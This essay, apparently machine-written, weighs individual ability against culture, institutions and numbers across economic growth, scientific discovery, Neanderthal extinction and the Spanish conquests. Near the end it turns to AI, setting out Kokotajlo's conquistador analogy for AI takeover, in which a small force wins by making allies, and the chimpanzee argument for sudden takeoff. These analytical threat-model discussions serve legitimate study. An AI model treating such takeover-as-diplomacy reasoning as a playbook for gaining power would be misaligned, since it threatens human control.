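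The timing argument rules out genetic improvement as the main cause of growth, but ability can also improve without genetic change, and higher ability probably helped twentieth-century economies grow. It cannot easily explain how growth began, because Britain industrialised about a century before it made schooling compulsory in 1880. Higher ability was also partly a result of growth, since richer societies could afford schools and better food.

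### Property rights, schooling or useful knowledge?

Economists who stress institutions argue that people invest more when rulers cannot seize the proceeds. In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this argument to England, where Parliament controlled taxation after the revolution of 1688 and the king could no longer easily break his promises to lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and interest rates later fell, which suggests that lenders had come to trust the state. But the historian Gregory Clark found no sign that the revolution changed the returns on private land and capital, and concluded that private property had been secure long before. The revolution may have done more for public borrowing than for private investment.

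Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared 64 former colonies in 2001 to estimate how institutions affect national income. A correlation between good institutions and wealth would prove little, because rich countries can afford better courts. The economists therefore used the death rates of early European settlers, which they expected to have affected early institutions but not to otherwise affect incomes today. They argued that colonists set up institutions for extracting wealth where many settlers died, and protections for property where settlers survived. Former colonies with high settler mortality still had weaker property rights in the late twentieth century and were much poorer. The estimates implied that Nigeria could become up to seven times as rich in the long run if its institutions were as good as Chile's.

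Edward Glaeser and three colleagues objected in 2004 that settlers brought their education and the habit of founding schools as well as institutions, so low settler mortality could have made a country rich through *human capital*, the skills and knowledge of its people. Glaeser and his colleagues found that schooling in 1960 predicted later growth better than constraints on government did. They also pointed out that South Korea was a dictatorship for much of its rapid growth and only later became democratic. In their view, poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later.

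The objection is strong against the claim that democracy or limited government has to come first, but weaker against the broader claim that institutions matter. North and South Koreans had a common history and similar schooling when their country was divided in 1945, yet by 2000 the South was many times richer. Two dictatorships had given people very different freedom to own businesses and trade. Individual ability does not explain the gap, whether one calls this a difference in policy or in institutions. The settler data also have problems, because many of the death rates came from neighbouring countries or from soldiers on campaign.

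Secure property alone does not produce inventions like the steam engine. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the start of sustained growth to a change in how educated Europeans treated *useful knowledge*, meaning knowledge of nature that people could put to practical use. Between about 1500 and 1700, scholars came to believe that such knowledge could improve material life. They exchanged letters and books across borders and competed for reputation. Europe's political divisions helped them, since a scholar whose ruler disliked his ideas could move or publish elsewhere. In Britain, instrument makers and engineers then turned ideas into working machines.

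Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, stresses that understanding often follows invention, citing early steam engines, which taught people about thermodynamics. The example also gives Mokyr some support, because Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had demonstrated in the previous century. But nobody could yet say how much work a given amount of heat could do, and many early textile machines owed little to science. Mokyr's theory is also hard to test, because only one region was first to industrialise.

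Part of this disagreement comes from people explaining different things. Comparisons between former colonies help explain which countries adopted existing techniques, while Mokyr is explaining where a steady supply of new techniques came from. His account seems more promising for that question, because merchants in many earlier societies had reasonably secure property and their economies still stopped growing.

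### How science corrects biased people

A published discovery is a public good, since anyone can use it without paying for the research. Gutenberg's partners kept their methods secret so that others couldn't use them for free. Scientific societies and journals, which date from the 1660s, encourage sharing by giving credit to whoever publishes a result first. This gives scientists who want fame a selfish reason to share what they know, and their rivals a selfish reason to look for mistakes in it.

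This arrangement makes use of a common bias. Henrich and Muthukrishna draw on work by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but bad at finding them in their own. In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. Of those who did not recognize the argument as their own, more than half rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

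Groups can reason better than their members do alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. But the puzzle has a clear answer that one student can prove to the rest, and most political questions and many scientific ones do not.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays, and many of his colleagues reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory the next year and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment. Blondlot's team kept reporting the same readings. Blondlot was intelligent and honest but still saw what he expected to see, and the error was exposed because his claim was public and Wood was free to check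 it.

The rules also have to make checking and criticism worthwhile. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that scientists cannot settle an argument by citing an ancient sage or a sacred text, and that some courts let their most junior members speak before hearing what senior members think. Where journals mainly reward striking results, researchers have less reason to check one another's work or report failures. Some journals now accept studies based on their question and methods, before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared psychology articles accepted this way with ordinary ones. The data supported each article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of those accepted in advance. Much of the gap probably reflects failures that would otherwise have gone unpublished, though researchers may also save their riskier ideas for the new format.

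## How much do exceptionally able individuals matter?

People who share a language, schools and institutions still differ in how well they reason and learn. If accumulated culture is the main reason humans dominate the planet, those differences should matter little, because somebody else with the same education would soon make any discovery that one person missed. This seems to have happened many times.

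### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture contains its ingredients. Once boats and steam engines existed, for example, he thought somebody was bound to combine them. The law professor Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), arguing that two or more teams working separately produced almost every significant new technology at about the same time.

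A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. The writer Brian Potter therefore began with about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for rival efforts to invent each one. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he reports that 105 of them had at least one other plausible attempt or description. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close, which is a high rate but far from "almost all".

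For ordinary research the rate is much lower. Economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* puts it at about 2–3% of scientific papers. Clancy notes that promising problems attract more people. In structural biology, papers on proteins that several teams had solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2.5% a year, there is a 60% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years; at 10% a year, that falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the loss of any one person would probably not prevent science's major discoveries, but would prevent many minor ones.

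The Cold War suggests how large the missing parts can be. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other for decades. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole fields in Moscow that few Americans worked on. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

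### Ripe for whom?

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that the necessary knowledge and tools were available, but ability may still have mattered. Leibniz, who invented calculus independently of Newton, was one of the ablest people in Europe, and thousands of others who could have read the same books did not invent it.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried, or how able they were. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it within ten years. On average three will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is only 5%. If each were a tenth as likely to succeed, the chance that nobody does would be 74%. The discovery looks inevitable in the first case only because the people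 working on it are good enough.

Merton thought that genius matters even when ideas are ripe for discovery, because it would take many other people to eventually make the discoveries of one great scientist. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, he counted at least 32 discoveries that the physicist Lord Kelvin and others made independently. It took 30 other people to match Kelvin's contributions. Henrich's model of learners has the same kind of trade-off between the quality of individuals and their number.

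The comparison somewhat overstates Kelvin's importance, since the other 30 also did work that he did not. Historians may also have searched his papers more thoroughly because he was famous. Merton used the term *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, for the tendency to give extra credit to people who are already famous. Opportunity may matter too. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked under earlier laureates when they were young. They may have learned from their teachers which problems were worth tackling, or the teachers may have been good at spotting talent.

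Some ideas also go undeveloped for a long time. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, cited in the blog (Roughly) Daily, everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together. But Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow at about the same time, so something else had probably been missing, perhaps the experience with microwaves that physicists gained from wartime radar.

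### Larger teams and longer training

Fewer researchers now work alone. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) reports that teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The study covered 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found the same trend in nearly every field. Teams also came to produce the most highly cited work, including in some fields where single authors had once produced most of it.

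One of them, the economist Benjamin Jones, thinks the growth of knowledge is responsible. He calls this the *burden of knowledge*. As a field grows, newcomers must study longer or specialise more narrowly before they can add to it, and specialists need collaborators. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that both responses reduce what any one innovator can do. Patent records fit this account, since inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and team size all rose. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) quotes his finding that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their famous work rose by six years during the twentieth century.

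Earlier inventors needed less preparation. The economic historian Zorina Khan studied British inventors from the years 1750 to 1930 and found few scientists, engineers or technicians among the great ones until late in the nineteenth century. Many had ordinary skills. These findings concern their training, so we can infer little from them about how clever they were.

The burden of knowledge weakens the case for the lone genius, but it may make some kinds of ability more valuable. If the main obstacle is the time it takes to learn a field, a person who learns twice as fast could master two fields and notice connections that two specialists would miss.

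### Gifted children as adults

The most direct way to find out whether ability matters is to measure it in children and see how their lives turn out. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began giving the SAT, an American university entrance test, to children of about 12 or 13. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski have since followed several thousand of the high scorers.

One of their reports, from 2014, covers 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. By about age 50, 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. The group as a whole had published 85 books and 7,572 scholarly articles and obtained 681 patents. Another report covers 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults.

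Even within the top 1%, people in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest quarter to earn a doctorate, hold a patent or get tenure at a leading university. This is evidence against the popular belief that intelligence makes no difference above a certain threshold.

A test at 13 does not measure inborn ability, though. By then the children had been at school for years, and many had educated parents. High scorers were better at mathematics, but they also got better opportunities, because the study's organisers encouraged some of them to take advanced courses early and universities admit students partly on tests like the SAT.

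Even among the world's best young mathematicians, both ability and home country predict later achievement. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé compared the effects of talent and opportunity by studying contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils marked out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life, but contestants from poorer countries published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

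### When leading scientists disappear

Studies of gifted people show how much they achieve, but somebody else might have done the same work in their place. Economists have therefore looked at what happens when a leading scientist suddenly dies or has to leave.

In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. After the deaths, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was no smaller for co-authors in distant cities, so the eminent scientists had probably contributed ideas more than day-to-day help.

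In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to whole fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field, but outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently, outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader, or the leader's allies had kept them out. A star can thus raise the output of close colleagues and still hold back other approaches.

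Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from 1933, which removed about 18% of the mathematicians at German universities. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to their productivity. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss was still visible decades later. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a university's buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect soon disappeared. Losing the most eminent scientists reduced output the most.

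Waldinger also found that the scientists who stayed did not become less productive when they lost good colleagues in their department. The departments declined mainly because they could not replace the scientists they had lost. The loss to science as a whole was smaller, since many of those dismissed continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the chemistry fields where German Jewish émigrés had worked.

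### When national leaders die

Scientists influence others mainly through ideas, while a head of government can give orders. In 2005 Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. Voters and generals often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so Jones and Olken limited their study to 57 leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths was close to random.

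A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, so growth need not rise or fall on average. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual after these deaths, in either direction, and found that it did. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 16% richer after a decade. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those without political parties or legislatures, but they found none in democracies.

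These results show that individuals can matter a great deal, but they are weak evidence about intelligence. China's economy grew faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but his successors had different goals, and few people would attribute the faster growth to their being cleverer. The contrast between autocracies and democracies also suggests that institutions largely determine how much one person's abilities, or mistakes, affect everyone else. William Easterly and Steven Pennings have since argued that growth fluctuates too much to tell which leaders deserve credit for it.

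### Do clever people make clever groups?

Groups do most of the important work, and able people may work badly together. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called *collective intelligence*, accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores.

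This factor had surprisingly little to do with the members' own intelligence. Its correlation with their average test score was 0.15, so average intelligence accounted for about 2% of the differences between groups. Groups did better when members took turns speaking, when they were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when more of them were women.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got almost the opposite result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group performance. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women affected group performance.

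In 2021 a team that included Woolley combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor. Members' individual skill helped predict it, but the way they worked together predicted it better. With so many groups, this result carries more weight than either of the earlier ones, although it comes partly from the researchers who proposed the theory. All these experiments used short tasks, mostly among strangers, whereas a research team that works together for years has time to learn who is good at what.

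### A nation's average

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that average ability matters much more to a nation than individual ability does to a person. Among people in the same country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages, while across countries, one extra point of average IQ goes with about 6% higher output per person. A ten-point difference would therefore go with about 10% higher wages for a person and nearly 80% higher output per person for a nation.

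Jones explains the difference by benefits that spread to other people. He argues that people with higher scores save more, vote for better policies and cooperate more, and that one careless worker can ruin what a whole team produces. He has some experimental evidence on cooperation, from comparing studies in which American students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or cheat. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

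Critics object first to the data. The best-known collection of national IQ scores relies on small and unrepresentative samples for many countries and has no test results for others. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues showed in 2010 that its compilers had left out many of the higher scores from sub-Saharan Africa. Wicherts and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same abilities there as in Europe.

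A more basic problem is that wealth also raises test scores, so the comparison between countries mixes the two effects. The 6% is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of how much ability raises wealth. The gap that opened between North and South Korea after 1945 shows how far incomes can diverge without any initial difference in ability.

### The Flynn effect

Average intelligence test scores have risen by nearly three points a decade. This rise, called the Flynn effect, is the clearest evidence that a society can raise its members' measured ability. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek confirmed it with results from almost four million people in 31 countries.

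Some gains were much faster. Between 1952 and 1982, the average score of Dutch men tested for military service rose about 20 points on a test of abstract patterns. By 1952 standards, about a quarter of the men tested in 1982 would have scored above 130, a common cut-off for giftedness, compared with about 2% in 1952. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, pointed out that nobody had noticed such an increase in gifted people. He concluded that the tests measure something narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense.

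His own explanation was that modern life teaches people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. A person in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Today most people say that both are mammals, which earns full marks. The change resembles the difference between Luria's villagers and people who had been to school. His explanation would also account for why scores rose much less for vocabulary and arithmetic than for abstract puzzles.

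Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of more than 730,000 conscripts and ruled out a genetic explanation, at least for Norway. Both the rise and the fall also appeared between older and younger brothers. Changes in which families have more children cannot produce differences within a family, so something in the brothers' surroundings must have changed.

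When studies attribute achievement to a person's ability, part of the credit therefore belongs to the culture that developed that ability. Differences between people at the same time still need not come only from their surroundings, because everyone's score can rise while the same people stay at the top.

### The human range

All these studies compare people with other people. Even someone who scores higher than 9,999 out of 10,000 people has a brain of roughly the same size as theirs, needs sleep and works for a few decades. An IQ score is only a ranking, so a score of 150 does not mean that a person reasons one and a half times as well as someone who scores 100.

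When people differ little in ability, ability can look less important than it is. Suppose that achievement is the sum of ability and luck, and that luck varies twice as much as ability. Ability then accounts for only 20% of the variation in achievement. If ability varied ten times as much and luck stayed the same, ability would account for 96%, even though each unit of ability would add no more to achievement than before. The small correlations in studies of human groups therefore do not show that ability would matter little for an agent far outside the human range.

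The calculation assumes that every extra unit of ability adds the same benefit, and no study of humans can test that. The benefit might shrink, because even a brilliant chemist has to wait for experiments to finish and needs other people to supply materials. It might also jump, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's computer model, where extra memory didn't help with finding patterns until it passed four or five items. Differences between species, such as the tenfold difference in learning speed between chimpanzees and young children, can be much larger than any in the records of gifted pupils or Nobel laureates.

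## When human groups collided, what decided the outcome?

Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* reaching Europe. Much later, a few hundred Spaniards landed in Mexico, and little more than two years afterwards they and their allies captured the capital of its largest empire. If better brains decide who prevails, the winners of both encounters should have been individually cleverer, but numbers or accumulated advantages could have let them prevail over people who were just as clever.

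### Neanderthal brains and tools

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) puts the average Neanderthal brain volume at 1,415 ml. The average was 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* of the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, and is 1,330 ml for people today. Neanderthal brains were thus larger on average than ours, but about 6% smaller than those of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. The two ranges overlapped widely, and a difference that small cannot explain much about the outcome when the groups met.

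The brains also differed in shape. Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while ours are rounder. According to *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*, reconstructions suggest that Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum on average, which might have affected their thinking and social skills, though this effect can't be tested on a skull.

Neanderthal artefacts suggest considerable ability. Neanderthals made glue from birch bark, which requires careful heating. About 176,000 years ago, somebody broke up stalagmites and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in France. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* attributes these structures to early Neanderthals. The evidence that Neanderthals used symbols is weaker. They collected eagle talons, possibly as ornaments, and some archaeologists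 credit them with cave paintings in Spain, although others dispute the dates. *Homo sapiens* left far more beads and figurines, but that is weak evidence of a mental difference, as the example of living foragers shows.

### The search for a genetic difference

Geneticists have looked for mutations that might have given *Homo sapiens* an advantage. Fewer than 100 differences in the building blocks of proteins separate nearly all living people from Neanderthals, according to *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*. The most famous is in the gene TKTL1. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version led to more neurons than the Neanderthal version in animals and in clumps of lab-grown brain tissue. They suggested it had helped enlarge the frontal lobe, which is important for planning.

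A few living people carry the Neanderthal version, which made a more direct test possible. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) found 62 carriers among about 455,000 British volunteers. Brain scans were available for five unrelated carriers, whose frontal lobes were ordinary in area and thickness. They also compared the educational qualifications of 30 carriers with those of similar people. Male carriers are the most informative because men have only one copy of this gene. Four of the nine male carriers had a degree.

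These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, and a Neanderthal gene might behave differently alongside thousands of other Neanderthal genes. But the results count strongly against the idea that this mutation alone made *Homo sapiens* much cleverer. Other candidates remain. For example, *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors* reports that dividing brain cells in modern humans make fewer mistakes with their chromosomes, but nobody knows whether this affects how people think.

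### Small populations

Most specialists now emphasise population. For Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, 216 researchers rated possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. These were some of the average ratings:

| Possible cause | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 3.19 |
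| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Chance fluctuations | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Technological advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 2.19 |

Small groups are vulnerable to bad luck. If only four children in a band survive to adulthood, there is a one in eight chance that they are all of the same sex. With 20 children, the chance is about one in 500,000. People in a sparse population may also struggle to find partners, which reduces births. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, modelled these problems together with inbreeding. They concluded that Neanderthals might have died out even if they had been mentally identical to *Homo sapiens* and had never competed with them.

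Neanderthals had survived for some 400,000 years, through several ice ages, and then vanished soon after another human species arrived. If bad luck alone caused their extinction, the timing would be a remarkable coincidence. The newcomers probably made things worse, but they need not have had a large advantage. If their population grew just 2% more per generation than the Neanderthals', the ratio between the two would change about fiftyfold in 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years.

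The larger population of *Homo sapiens* also needs explaining. Larger and better connected populations can maintain more difficult skills, as Henrich's model predicts, but better planning or language could have made those populations larger. Population size may therefore be an alternative to a cognitive explanation or one step in it.

### What ancient DNA supports

In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Nearly all late Neanderthals in Europe belonged to a single maternal line that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France, where a group had survived a very cold period. That group's descendants spread from Spain to the Caucasus. The population then shrank sharply between about 44,500 and 42,000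 years ago.

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of inbreeding in DNA from 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France. Earlier work in Siberia had revealed mating between close relatives, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* attributes deformities in a Spanish group to inbreeding. The Belgian and French Neanderthals therefore probably lived in larger or better connected groups. Harmful mutations had not built up among them over time either. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said the population did not seem to be dying out (Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*).

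The two findings are compatible, because genetic diversity falls slowly when a population shrinks. In a population reduced to 1,000 breeding adults, chance removes only about 5% of the diversity in 100 generations, or 2,500 years. The Neanderthals' numbers could therefore have collapsed before their genes deteriorated much. The new evidence comes mainly from one region, but it weakens inbreeding as a general explanation for their extinction. Small numbers and competition remain plausible causes.

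Another possibility is that *Homo sapiens* absorbed the Neanderthals by having children with them. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues considered 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years. All of them contain Neanderthal DNA, and four come from people who had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Yet none of 16 late Neanderthals had any recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Mixed children may have grown up mostly among *Homo sapiens*, which would have drawn people away from Neanderthal groups. But most of the mixing seems to have happened outside northwestern Europe, so absorption is unlikely to explain what happened to the Neanderthals there.

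Some of the earliest *Homo sapiens* in Europe also have few or no living descendants. Whatever mental abilities our species had, they did not guarantee that a small group would last.

### Cortés in Mexico

The Spanish and the peoples they conquered belonged to the same species, and there is no good evidence that they differed in inborn intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with 500 to 600 men, about 15 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, but many of them resented paying tribute to its capital, Tenochtitlan. The independent state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him.

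The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the capital, where they took him hostage and tried to rule through him. Much of the traditional story of his meek surrender comes from a letter Cortés wrote to his king, according to a Kirkus review of a book by the historian Matthew Restall. Cortés's expedition was illegal, so he had good reason to claim that Moctezuma had submitted willingly.

In 1520 Cortés left Tenochtitlan to meet a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, defeated it and recruited the survivors. When he returned, the city's people rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. Those who escaped took refuge in Tlaxcala and built a new coalition. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The city fell that August.

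### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor several years earlier, and his sons Atahualpa and Huáscar had fought a civil war over the succession, which Atahualpa had just won. He agreed to meet the Spaniards at Cajamarca, where they ambushed his lightly armed retinue, killed thousands and captured him. His army did not counterattack, and Atahualpa kept giving orders as a prisoner until the Spaniards executed him in 1533.

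Pizarro then allied himself with some of Atahualpa's enemies, took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a new emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards overcame the last Inca stronghold only in 1572, 40 years after they had seized Atahualpa in an afternoon. Manco's victories suggest that the Spaniards' early advantage came partly from surprise, which faded as the Incas learned how the Spaniards fought.

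### Germs, steel and native allies

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond used Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa to explain why Europeans conquered the Americas and not the reverse. He attributed the conquest to steel weapons, horses, ships, writing, centralised government and infectious disease, and traced these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and large animals suitable for farming, which supported dense populations. People who lived close to livestock caught diseases from the animals and acquired some immunity. Diamond rejected differences in inborn intelligence as a cause.

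Steel and horses mattered greatly in open battle. Guns mattered less, because they were few and slow to reload. Writing is the least convincing of Diamond's explanations. He thought the Spaniards had learned about distant peoples from books, while Atahualpa had no way of learning what had happened in Mexico. But Pizarro was illiterate and could have heard about Cortés by word of mouth, and Cortés defeated Moctezuma even though the Aztecs had a form of writing.

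In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues against the story that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. He stresses that native and African fighters vastly outnumbered them, and that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, complains that earlier historians had already dismantled many of the myths. That criticism of Restall's originality does not affect his point about who did the fighting.

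Diamond and Restall partly answer different questions. Restall explains where the armies came from, and Diamond helps explain why Spaniards were in the Americas and why they were useful allies. A native civil war alone would not explain why Spain ended up ruling both sides. Spain's Tlaxcalan allies received privileges but not the empire. Over the following decades, further epidemics killed much of the native population while ships kept bringing more Spaniards.

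### Kokotajlo's argument from conquest

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, used the conquests to challenge the common assumption that an AI could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. He pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had started with a tiny share of the local resources, little information and only moderately better technology, and had quarrelled with other Spaniards throughout.

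His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, sometimes faced enemies with more cannon, and had no help from epidemics. Three such successes by people from the same small region within a few decades are unlikely to be luck.

Kokotajlo also asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests in places such as the Canary Islands and the coast of Africa. Pizarro's plan closely resembled what Cortés had done. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described military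 takeover as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle.

Critics replied that disease was mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo pointed out that smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, he argued, they would still have been about a thousand times stronger than the invaders. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can weaken a state out of proportion to the number of people it kills. In Peru, disease also helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo accepted that disorder had probably helped the invaders, but added that wars and rebellions often produce similar disorder without an epidemic.

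Restall's point about allies is a more serious problem for the comparison of strength. Kokotajlo puts the Aztec force in the final battle for Tenochtitlan at between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so counting the allies, the two sides may have been about equal in number. A thousand Spaniards helped one coalition defeat another and later gained control of the winners. This fits Kokotajlo's description of takeover as diplomacy, but it is poor evidence that a small advantage in technology can make up for being vastly outnumbered.

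### Ability, experience and existing power

Some people have explained these outcomes by individual intelligence. A minority of specialists think it was important in the Neanderthals' disappearance, and older histories portrayed Cortés and Pizarro as exceptionally clever, according to a Post Hole article on Restall's book. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that one small region produced so many born geniuses at the same time. Skills learned on earlier expeditions and passed on to later ones are accumulated knowledge, even if it took able commanders to use them.

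The conquests were fast because the Spaniards could take over existing systems of government. They ruled through local nobles, who continued to collect tribute and organise labour. Where there was no such system, similar men with similar weapons did much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528 and found no empire to capture. Only four members of his expedition are known to have made it back to Spanish territory. The Maya had many separate states, and the last of them held out until 1697. Neanderthals had no tribute system or central government to seize, and modern humans took thousands of years to replace them.

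## Does the rise of humans suggest that AI would pull ahead suddenly?

Some AI researchers see the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a precedent for AI. They argue that if a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet, a modest change to an AI system might produce one that leaves humans far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in 2008, in a debate that fills more than 700 pages when collected. Their subject was *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

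### The chimpanzee analogy

Yudkowsky (2013) set out his side most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' (the usual figure is nearer three) and have much the same parts.
2. Evolution had time to make only limited changes to their design.
3. Humans are nevertheless enormously more powerful than chimpanzees.
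4. So some small changes to a mind bring enormous gains.
5. AI developers could come across such a change too, and they work far faster than evolution.

The second premise rests on some standard population genetics. Suppose a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction *s*. In a population of *N*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and if it succeeds it takes about

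2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

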